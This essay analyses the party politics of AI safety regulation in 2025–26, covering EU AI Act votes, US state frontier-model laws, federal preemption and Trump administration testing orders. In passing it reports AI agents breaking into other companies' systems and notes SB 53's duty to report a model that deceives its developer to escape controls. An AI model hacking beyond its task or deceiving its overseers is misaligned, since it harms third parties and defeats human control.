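Even the two members who steered the text through Parliament described it differently. European Parliament Research quotes Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the People's Party, telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, stressed that the omnibus preserved the Act's structure and strengthened protections where possible. Members could therefore vote yes whether they wanted less regulation or hoped to save most of it.

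The August deadline also gave members a reason to support the delay, since even someone who disliked it could think that starting the high-risk duties without finished standards would be worse.

Separate votes on each part would have been a better test. Pisonero Hernàndez, in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, describes two suitable ECR amendments. One would have specified that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The other would have tied the "high-risk" label more closely to a real safety function. A majority supported the compromise in June, so Parliament never voted on them. It did vote on a Patriots motion to reject the whole agreement, which failed by 468 to 135 with 51 abstentions. But a member could support that motion either to protect the AI Act or to demand deeper cuts.

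The March vote has the same weakness, since that text also contained a ban on nudifiers. Because both texts contained the ban, it cannot explain why the right changed its vote, though it probably raised support on the left both times. Taken with the debate, the votes show an ideological order. The Left and the Greens wanted no loosening of the rules, the centre accepted a little, and the groups further right wanted more. Without the debate, the vote totals would suggest that the radical left and the radical right had something in common.

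### Sweden and France

National delegations differed almost as much as political groups did. In June, 90 per cent of the Swedish members who took part voted for the omnibus, compared with 73 per cent of Germans, 50 per cent of Italians and 10 per cent of the French.

France's figure is surprising, because Emmanuel Macron's government had been arguing for lighter rules since 2023. The figure is largely due to Marine Le Pen's National Rally, which holds more French seats than any other party and belongs to the Patriots. But Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that most French Socialists and most French members of Renew, the group that includes Macron's allies, abstained too. Eleven of Renew's French members had already abstained in March, when the rest of the group was nearly unanimous.

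Sweden's vote shows that a party's role in national politics can matter more than its European group's position. All 21 Swedish members voted, 19 in favour and two against. The ECR cast no votes against, so its three Swedish members, from the nationalist Sweden Democrats, must have voted in favour while most of their group abstained. Their party was then supporting Ulf Kristersson's government from outside the cabinet. Kristersson, whose party includes Kokalari, had called for a pause in the AI Act a year earlier.

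In Italy's case, however, governing at home evidently did not oblige a party to support the compromise in Strasbourg. Giorgia Meloni's party leads the Italian government and has 24 members in the ECR. The ECR cast 13 votes in favour, three of them Swedish, so at most ten of the 24 voted for it. National governments adopted the text through the Council two weeks later, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, though the Council can pass such a law without every government's agreement.

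### The parties that usually govern

Ideology does matter, as the left-right explanation claims. Radical-left speakers are far more likely than conservatives to describe AI as a threat to workers and to ask for restrictions, and positions in the debate on the omnibus followed a similar left-right order.

But in most of these countries, power passes among conservatives, Christian democrats, liberals and social democrats, and rarely between conservatives and the radical left. All four of these party families proposed enabling AI more often than restricting it, and their groups in the European Parliament supported the omnibus by 84 per cent or more. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain, the two parties were already fairly close on AI. If being in office also makes parties friendlier to AI, Labour would have moved even closer to the outgoing government's position.

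This makes it less surprising that governments of different parties retreated from AI safety together in 2025, but it does not explain why they did. Parties with similar positions could respond alike to slow growth, a threat from Washington or an alarming Chinese model. Their positions may also be similar because voters near the centre decide most elections, in which case public opinion explains their agreement better than pressure from investors does.

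Smaller parties can still affect policy when a government needs their votes. A social democratic prime minister who depends on the radical left has a reason to regulate AI, which one with a majority of 170 does not have. A conservative who depends on the radical right has a reason to loosen the rules further.

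## Do US states divide by party over AI safety?

American states share a president and a national economy, so they allow a closer comparison of parties than countries do. In 2026 Republicans controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers (a "trifecta") in 23 states, and Democrats did in 16. If the left-right explanation is correct, the two groups of states should have behaved differently.

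US states divided by party on frontier AI, where only Democratic states passed laws. On most other AI subjects the parties acted much alike, and the Democratic governors of California and New York weakened or blocked the strictest bills that reached them.

### Which party writes the bills

Democrats introduce more state AI measures than Republicans do. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, counted 260 AI measures that state legislators introduced that year by 27 June. Democrats introduced 173, Republicans introduced 84, and the parties introduced three jointly. Republicans held more than half of all state legislative seats, so Democrats introduced about two and a half times as many per seat. Democrats also wrote most of the sweeping bills, which set strict duties for developers or businesses.

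Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, and only 22 of the 260 had passed. Texas, a Republican state, had passed the most. Few of the bills were AI safety policy in the sense of preventing serious harm from the most capable systems. The largest group, 53 bills, concerned sexual images made or shared without consent, and the next largest concerned elections.

The gap between the parties is much smaller for laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that 61 per cent of Republican trifectas and 69 per cent of Democratic ones had enacted at least one AI law by 1 July. That works out at 14 of 23 and 11 of 16, so one fewer Democratic state would have nearly closed the gap. (His totals are far higher than those of Dawson and colleagues, with 121 laws by the same date in 2025. The two teams evidently count different things as AI laws, so it is safer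 to compare the parties within each count.)

Sponsors from both parties backed 32 per cent of the laws in 2025 and 31 per cent in 2026. Among main sponsors alone, the figures were only 11 and 7 per cent. The two parties increasingly legislated on the same subjects, but their legislators did not work together more often. In 2025 only California and New York, both Democratic, passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. In 2026 six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control did. The parties still disagreed about the details, and Republican bills were more likely to require strong age checks and a role for parents.

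The pattern looks different for frontier AI. California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025 and Illinois did in 2026, while no Republican state had one by mid-2026. If three such laws were distributed at random among the 39 trifectas, all three would be in Democratic states about one time in sixteen. This is suggestive but not strong evidence of a party divide. Galton's problem weakens it further, because the laws were not independent: New York borrowed from California, and Illinois from both. Thirteen of the sixteen Democratic trifectas also had no such law. Connecticut, one of the thirteen, considered the same template but adopted only its whistleblower protections.

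### How an AI bill becomes partisan

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, is the best study of why some AI bills divide the parties and others don't, but its evidence predates ChatGPT. The study surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in the winter of 2021–22 and then traced debates over AI laws in three states.

In the survey, the parties agreed that there was a problem but not on how to address it. About 65 per cent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Republicans were also much keener to listen to private companies. These figures are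 rough because only about 2 per cent of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and none of them were from California or Texas.

The debates show how the same technology could unite a legislature one year and split it the next.

In 2019, an Idaho Republican proposed a bill requiring proof that software used to predict whether a defendant is safe to release before trial was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was a bias problem, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a duty to open the software to public inspection. The bill then passed unanimously. It also shows that industry sometimes wants regulation, since it had help from bail insurance companies, whose business the software threatened.

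Illinois passed a law the same year requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. Both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they hired and rejected. A bloc of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it carried no penalties.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on racial discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurers testifying on one side and civil rights groups on the other. A much stricter bill the next year, which restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, won some Republican votes. Academics were the largest group of witnesses on that bill, and the police were divided.

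Jacobson and colleagues use these cases to identify four things that can make an AI bill partisan: how its sponsors define the problem, what tool they choose, who testifies, and which older area of policy it touches. The parties split over race and heavy reporting duties, but not over transparency or unfamiliar technical dangers.

None of these bills concerned frontier AI, but the argument implies that Republicans should find it easier to accept a bill that asks a few large companies to publish their plans for preventing a biological attack than one about racial bias in hiring. Much of what followed fits that prediction. But the researchers point out that AI developers lobbied in a scattered way in those years and have since become more coordinated.

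Republican officials also became more willing to regulate AI after ChatGPT appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and again in 2023. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, which halved the gap. As in the legislators' survey, party affected the policies officials wanted much more than the effects they expected AI to have.

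### California rejects one frontier law and adopts another

In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, the strictest frontier AI bill that any state legislature had approved. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, developers would have needed

- safety measures in place before they began training a model;
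- the ability to shut the model down;
- a yearly audit by an outside party;
- a system for reporting safety incidents within 72 hours.

Most of the industry opposed it, as did the eight Democratic members of Congress who worried about the state's innovation economy.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill ignored whether a company was using its model for anything risky.

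Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, from the same senator, Scott Wiener. Like SB 1047, the new law singles out the largest models, so his stated objection to the earlier bill cannot have been decisive. SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It differs from SB 1047 in how much it demands. It has no shutdown requirement, no duties before training and no outside audits. Developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Newsom said the law showed that California could protect its communities while its AI industry kept thriving.

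The newsletter quotes the Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by Google, Amazon and Meta, as saying that the law "does not impose any meaningful safety duty". This goes a little too far, because a developer that breaks its own published plan is breaking the law. But each company decides how demanding its plan will be.

The newsletter also complains that companies have nothing to report until somebody has been hurt. That is mostly right, though they must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

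SB 53 can be read as an advance, because it created California's first duties for frontier developers, or as a retreat, because it is much weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. He signed SB 53 eight months after Trump revoked the federal reporting duty. Changes in law deserve the most weight, and on that measure California moved in the opposite direction to Washington.

### New York copies California and Illinois goes further

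New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with binding safety duties and fines of up to $30 million. According to the newsletter's sources, Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, crossed out much of the text by hand and replaced it with wording close to California's SB 53. Meanwhile, an industry-funded political group was running advertisements against one of the bill's sponsors. The final version lowered the maximum fine to $3 million but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's.

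Hochul said she followed California to give the leading technology states a common standard while the federal government failed to act. Companies do save money when two large states have the same requirements. But the shorter deadline shows she was willing to differ from California, so a wish for uniformity does not fully explain why she gave up the stronger duties.

She signed in December 2025, about a week after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. His order can't have caused most of the bill's weakening, because the industry had already been attacking it for months.

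Illinois followed in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Like the other two laws, it requires large developers to write plans for preventing catastrophes. It also requires a yearly independent audit, one of the duties that California had dropped. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the auditor reviews whether a company follows its own policies. A company with an undemanding policy could therefore still pass.

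Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the law on 6 July. He spoke of transparency and accountability, though *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026) also quotes him on the "tremendous growth" that well-managed AI could bring. He told reporters that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

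Illinois Republicans did not treat the bill as partisan, and it passed almost unanimously. We would expect this from the study of earlier debates, since the bill was about weapons, power cuts and hacking. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic also helped, because legislators of either party find it easier to regulate companies that say they don't object.

### A Republican bill in Utah

The most useful case for separating party from other causes is a Republican bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who once worked in sales at Google, proposed the AI Transparency Act, HB 286, for the 2026 session. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill very similar to California's law, with the same computing threshold and the same $500 million line for the heaviest duties. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents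 to the state within 15 days. Fiefia added a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use, and a right for whistleblowers to sue.

The bill cleared a House committee without a single vote against. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. (Fiefia withdrew it, by the account of Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.)

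This is better evidence of direct pressure than anything from abroad. The letter is dated and concerned a particular frontier AI bill, which failed soon afterwards. But this is only one case, and most bills fail for ordinary reasons. Some Utah senators may have disliked the bill anyway. Still, the lack of opposition in committee makes it hard to argue that Republican legislators in general could not accept a frontier AI law.

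In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote. His win shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, but not that voters wanted his bill, since few people choose a state senator for his views on frontier models.

The table compares the frontier bills. All four states were trifectas at the time.

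| Bill | Governing party | Main duties for large developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Democrats | Safety measures before training, shutdown ability, outside audits, reports within 72 hours | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Democrats | Published safety plan, reports within 15 days | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Democrats | Published safety plan, reports within 72 hours | Signed in weaker form, December 2025 |
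| Utah HB 286 | Republicans | Published safety plan, child protection plan, reports within 15 days | Died after White House letter, early 2026 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Democrats | Safety plan, yearly independent audit | Signed, July 2026 |

Utah and Illinois make a good pair for Mill's method of difference. Both considered their bills in 2026, after Trump's order. Neither is home to a leading frontier developer, and both bills had some Republican support. Yet Illinois passed its bill and Utah didn't. The main differences are the governing party and the White House letter, which are probably connected, since a Republican president can ask a favour of a Republican Senate leader. The Democratic sponsor in Illinois, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that her state was "pretty independent".

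### Colorado, Texas and Florida

Three other states are often cited in arguments about party and AI, although none has a law on frontier models.

Colorado's Democrats passed the first broad state AI law in 2024. It was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed it but warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation, and he asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect. In 2025 he was one of the few prominent Democrats to support a federal moratorium on state AI laws. That August the legislature postponed the Colorado law's start from February to June 2026.

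The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By then, Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

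Polis already had doubts about the law in 2024, when Biden was president, and the postponement came before Trump's order. The Justice Department may have hastened the law's end, but the lawsuits don't fully explain it. The EU similarly postponed its high-risk rules after they had passed but before they applied.

Republican-led Texas had a similar outcome. A Republican legislator first proposed a bill like Colorado's, with duties for companies that build or use high-risk systems. The law that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 is far narrower and places no special duties on frontier developers. It bans developing or using AI to deliberately commit certain wrongs, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

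So a Democratic state and a Republican one both gave up the same plan. Brennen describes 2026 as the "near total collapse" of broad state protection against discrimination by algorithms. On this subject the states look like the countries, in that both left and right retreated, although Colorado had gone further before it did.

In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis opposed federal attempts to stop states from legislating on AI. He responded to Trump's December order by saying that "an executive order can't block the states". He had just proposed an AI bill of rights, chiefly to protect children and consumers. DeSantis is firmly on the right of the Republican Party, so his position is evidence against a simple link between conservatism and deregulating AI. But his proposals dealt with parents, personal data and the local cost of data centres rather than catastrophic risk, so they don't show that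 Republicans want rules like California's.

### Washington tries to override the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides or forbids state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, but a president cannot do it just by signing an order. That is why the argument over preemption has kept returning to Congress since 2025.

In May 2025 the Republican-controlled House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Republican senators rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the idea, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

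The opposition was weaker than that vote suggests. A compromise to shorten the ban had just collapsed, and once the ban was certain to fail, even its main supporter, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, the vote shows that Republicans were too divided to pass it. They disagreed partly about AI and partly about federalism, because many conservatives object to Washington overruling states on any subject.

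After the Senate refused to restrict state AI laws by statute, Trump tried to do so by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Laws on child safety and data centres were among the exceptions. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order does not claim to eliminate them directly, but defending a law in court costs a state money even if the state wins.

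In March 2026 the administration also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Neither move was a statute, and by late November no court had settled whether the administration's arguments were right.

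The evidence that the order deterred states from passing AI laws is weak. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. But ten of the 21 states without one were still in session, and Brennen could not find a simple pattern in which states held back. States without a new law did have more broadband money at stake on average, about $921 million against $742 million, as one might expect if the order had deterred them. But California was widely expected to pass a law, and that alone would give the states with laws the higher average.

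The order may have affected what states legislated on more than how much they legislated. States were especially active in 2026 on child safety and data centres, two areas that were to be left alone under the order. Both issues matter to voters in every state, including parents and people with rising electricity bills. Brennen suspects a connection with the order, but grants that both would have attracted attention anyway.

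### Where the federal bills stand

In June 2026 two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as an attempt to set national standards while keeping America's lead. The draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, had signed a letter opposing the freeze.

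Obernolte and Trahan tried again on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties would vary with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports among these duties. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Those three areas are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and of Fiefia's bill. States would keep their rules on protecting minors, on companies that only use AI and on their own purchases.

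The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules, but it would also create the first federal statutory duties for frontier developers, which would apply in Utah and Texas as well as California. Whether safety rules became stricter overall would depend on the bill's final requirements and on how quickly Congress could update them. Fiefia, who dislikes the idea of a three-year limit on the states, told the December panel covered by Keith that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

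The bill's wording was already changing in late 2026. An outline that Trahan published on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which states could go beyond the federal minimum but not below it. Someone would then have to decide whether a state's law was more protective than the federal one, which is not obvious if, say, the state law had a shorter reporting deadline but no audits. The technology industry instead wants a single set of rules for all fifty states. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told the same panel that conflicting requirements were hardest on small businesses and could drive some services out of particular states. That argument is stronger for chatbot and hiring laws, which affect thousands of companies, than for frontier laws, which apply to a handful of very large ones.

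No such bill was close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats then won the November elections and will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trump can still veto what they pass, so a bill will probably need some Republican support.

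Both parties have members on each side of the preemption debate. Among Republicans, Trump and Cruz want Washington to override the states, while DeSantis and Fiefia don't. Most Democrats oppose preemption, but Polis supported a moratorium and Trahan co-wrote one. Fiefia does think the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which suggests that he saw his own bill partly as a substitute for action Congress had failed to take.

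### Party, companies or Washington?

The broadest attempt to explain which AI bills pass suggests that no single cause is enough. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 386 bills from 2025 using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. The six conditions included the governor's party, how the state votes, its income and the strength of its business environment.

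A weak business environment was the condition most strongly linked with bills not passing. The combination of a rich state and Democratic-leaning voters was also linked with this outcome. The researchers suggest that nobody pushes a complicated bill forward in states with few technology firms, and that powerful firms oppose such bills in states that have them. A Democratic governor seemed to protect bills from outright defeat without ensuring that they passed.

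The researchers mostly acknowledge that those explanations are guesses. Together, the explanations are hard to disprove because a strong industry can account for either result. The six yes-or-no conditions also allow 64 combinations, more than there are states. The bills covered everything from deepfakes to government purchasing, and those on government's own use of AI passed most easily. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that party decides everything, as does earlier research cited by Jacobson and colleagues, in which one-party control of a state did not seem to explain whether it adopted AI laws.

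Party is the best predictor of whether a state has a frontier AI law. This is the strongest evidence for the left-right explanation in the comparison, since abroad the British and Australian Labour parties dropped their plans while Japan's conservatives revived theirs. But being Democratic was far from enough to ensure that a state had a law, and Utah's committee vote suggests that the difference between the parties is partly due to the president. A few Republican states might have passed a law under a Republican president who liked or ignored such laws.

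Party is a much worse predictor of how strict a law is. Democratic governors removed the toughest duties in both California and New York, against the wishes of Democratic legislators. The governors may have been more cautious about regulating AI because they answer for their state's economy and tax revenue in a way that a single legislator does not. Similarly, parties in government describe AI more favourably than parties in opposition.

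The presence of AI companies is a better guide than party to how strict a state's law is, though there are very few cases to compare. California, where most of the leading developers are based, dropped outside audits, while Illinois, where none is based, adopted them. But Illinois acted a year later, when the models were more capable and OpenAI had come to support audits, so timing could explain the difference equally well. California also still passed a law, and the industry's presence may even have prompted it, because the state's legislators know more about AI companies than most and hear from their employees.

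California also has more leverage over developers than Britain does. A developer can hardly stop selling models in a state with one of the largest economies in the world, and it cannot escape the law by moving its headquarters to Texas if it still has customers in San Francisco. That may be why Newsom felt able to sign a frontier law while British ministers worried about losing access to the models, though it explains Illinois less well.

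Federal pressure alone is the weakest predictor of state action. Three Democratic governors signed frontier laws while Trump was opposing state regulation, two of them after his December order. The pressure seems to have worked only in Utah, where its targets were from his own party. One Republican legislature is too few to be sure of this, but Utah may soon provide a second test, because Fiefia will enter the state Senate in January and plans to reintroduce the bill.

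## Why did the Trump administration reconsider safety testing in 2026?

In February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans. By mid-June, Donald Trump had signed an order inviting those companies to submit their most capable models for testing before release, and his Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using two of them. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress throughout, so a change of party cannot explain the shift.

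### The Mythos shock

In April Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Such a model could help attackers break into a bank or a hospital, or help defenders find the flaws first, so governments had reason both to fear it and to want early access. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) connects the announcement directly to the White House's decision to "reverse course and back some safety measures".

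The warnings at Bletchley had mostly been about models that did not exist yet. This time a company was holding back a model it could have sold, Mythos, and government experts could test how dangerous it was themselves. Mythos also worried officials in Japan, who cited it when they revised their national AI plan. Several governments were reacting to the same few models, so Galton's problem applies to the renewed interest in safety as much as to the retreat.

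On 5 May CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies often give testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

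Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a "sharp change" from putting innovation first without guardrails. That describes the White House's attitude better than CAISI's testing, which had continued through the retreat. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements in August 2024, under Joe Biden, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit Trump's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and more companies had agreed to testing.

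### The order Trump would not sign

Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May. Under the order, companies would have voluntarily given federal agencies access to their frontier models up to 90 days before release, so that the agencies could look for dangerous capabilities and fix weaknesses before hackers exploited them. The Decoder reports that Trump cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

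Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, warning that the reviews could slow development. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's AI adviser until March. The three men also had allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, according to Semafor.

AI companies disagreed about the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary system. Musk probably objected more to a formal review period than to testing itself, since his company xAI had signed its own testing agreement with CAISI sixteen days earlier.

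Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation", and dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The calls came before the cancellation, but he might have had second thoughts without them.

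### The order he did sign

Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how reviews should work:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
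3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water.

The order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks had secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms while others wanted compulsory reviews. So the lobbying delayed the order by less than two weeks but cut the maximum review period by two thirds.

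The Congressional Research Service pointed out that developers could decline the review and that it might be too short to find every risk. Biden had required developers to report on the same ability to find software flaws, but Trump revoked that requirement fifteen months before Mythos appeared. Trump's new order offered the government access to the models themselves, which is more useful than a report, but only if the developer agreed.

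### A compulsory block on two models

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5. Officials asked the company to pause the release. When it declined, the Commerce Department sent a letter on 12 June requiring a licence to export either model, or even to transfer it within the United States, with penalties for violations. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes no public version of the letter, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government had not disclosed it.

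Anthropic took both models offline to comply. The Associated Press (2026) called the government's action its most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI. It went further than Biden's reporting requirement, which did not stop anyone from releasing a model.

Commerce's action did not strictly contradict the order of ten days earlier, because it relied on export controls and the order had said only that its own section on frontier models did not authorise licensing. But a company deciding whether to volunteer its next model now knew that Commerce had acted this way after Anthropic turned down a request.

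Still, this was one letter about two models, and an official told Axios that the government might need only a few weeks to strengthen its own defences. The letter shows that the administration was willing to override a leading company in an emergency, but it did not create a rule for future models.

### A framework nobody outside could read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The companies at a meeting the next day agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported more than a month later that the framework was still secret.

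Hiding the exact test makes sense, because a published list of dangerous cyber abilities could help attackers. The case for hiding how long reviews last in practice, or which companies get early access, seems weaker. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the framework has delayed or changed any release.

### The September accord

During the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to review the results. They also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary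 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. The signatories wrote that over time it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth.

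On 4 December, Trump's AI task force met the six companies again and set a deadline for hiring auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire them by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines make the companies' promises easier to check, but there is still no legal penalty for missing them.

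### Talking to China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Publicly, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He said that was China's position too, although Xi used the visit to urge safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

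The visit nevertheless produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for handling AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump told reporters he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading".

By the time they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he was talking about "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, but neither phrase came with a list of what developers could or could not do. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. An incident channel could be very useful if an AI system caused damage that one country mistook for an attack by the other, but it doesn't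 limit what either country builds.

### What was in force by December

Most of what the administration announced in 2026 left developers free to refuse.

| Date | Measure | Could a developer refuse? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI testing agreements with three more companies | Yes, by not signing | Agreed and announced |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Yes; it binds only federal agencies | In force, with a secret testing threshold |
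| 12 June | Licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No | Imposed on one company, as a temporary measure |
| 26 September | US-China dialogue and incident channel | Does not apply to developers | Agreed, without limits on models |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Yes | Auditors due by 31 December |
| 19 November | US-China guardrails | Does not apply to developers | Undefined |

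Of the five signs of a retreat, official language changed the most, and the safety institute took on more work. Congress passed no new law on frontier models, and the reporting duty that Trump revoked in 2025 was not restored.

### Why a fixed position or constant pressure is not enough

The Trump administration changed its policy in 2026 even though the same party was still in power. The domestic partisan explanation can't account for this by itself, because if Republicans simply opposed AI safety policy, the administration should have carried on as it did in 2025. The change also counts against the left-right explanation, as do Sanae Takaichi's draft penalties in Japan.

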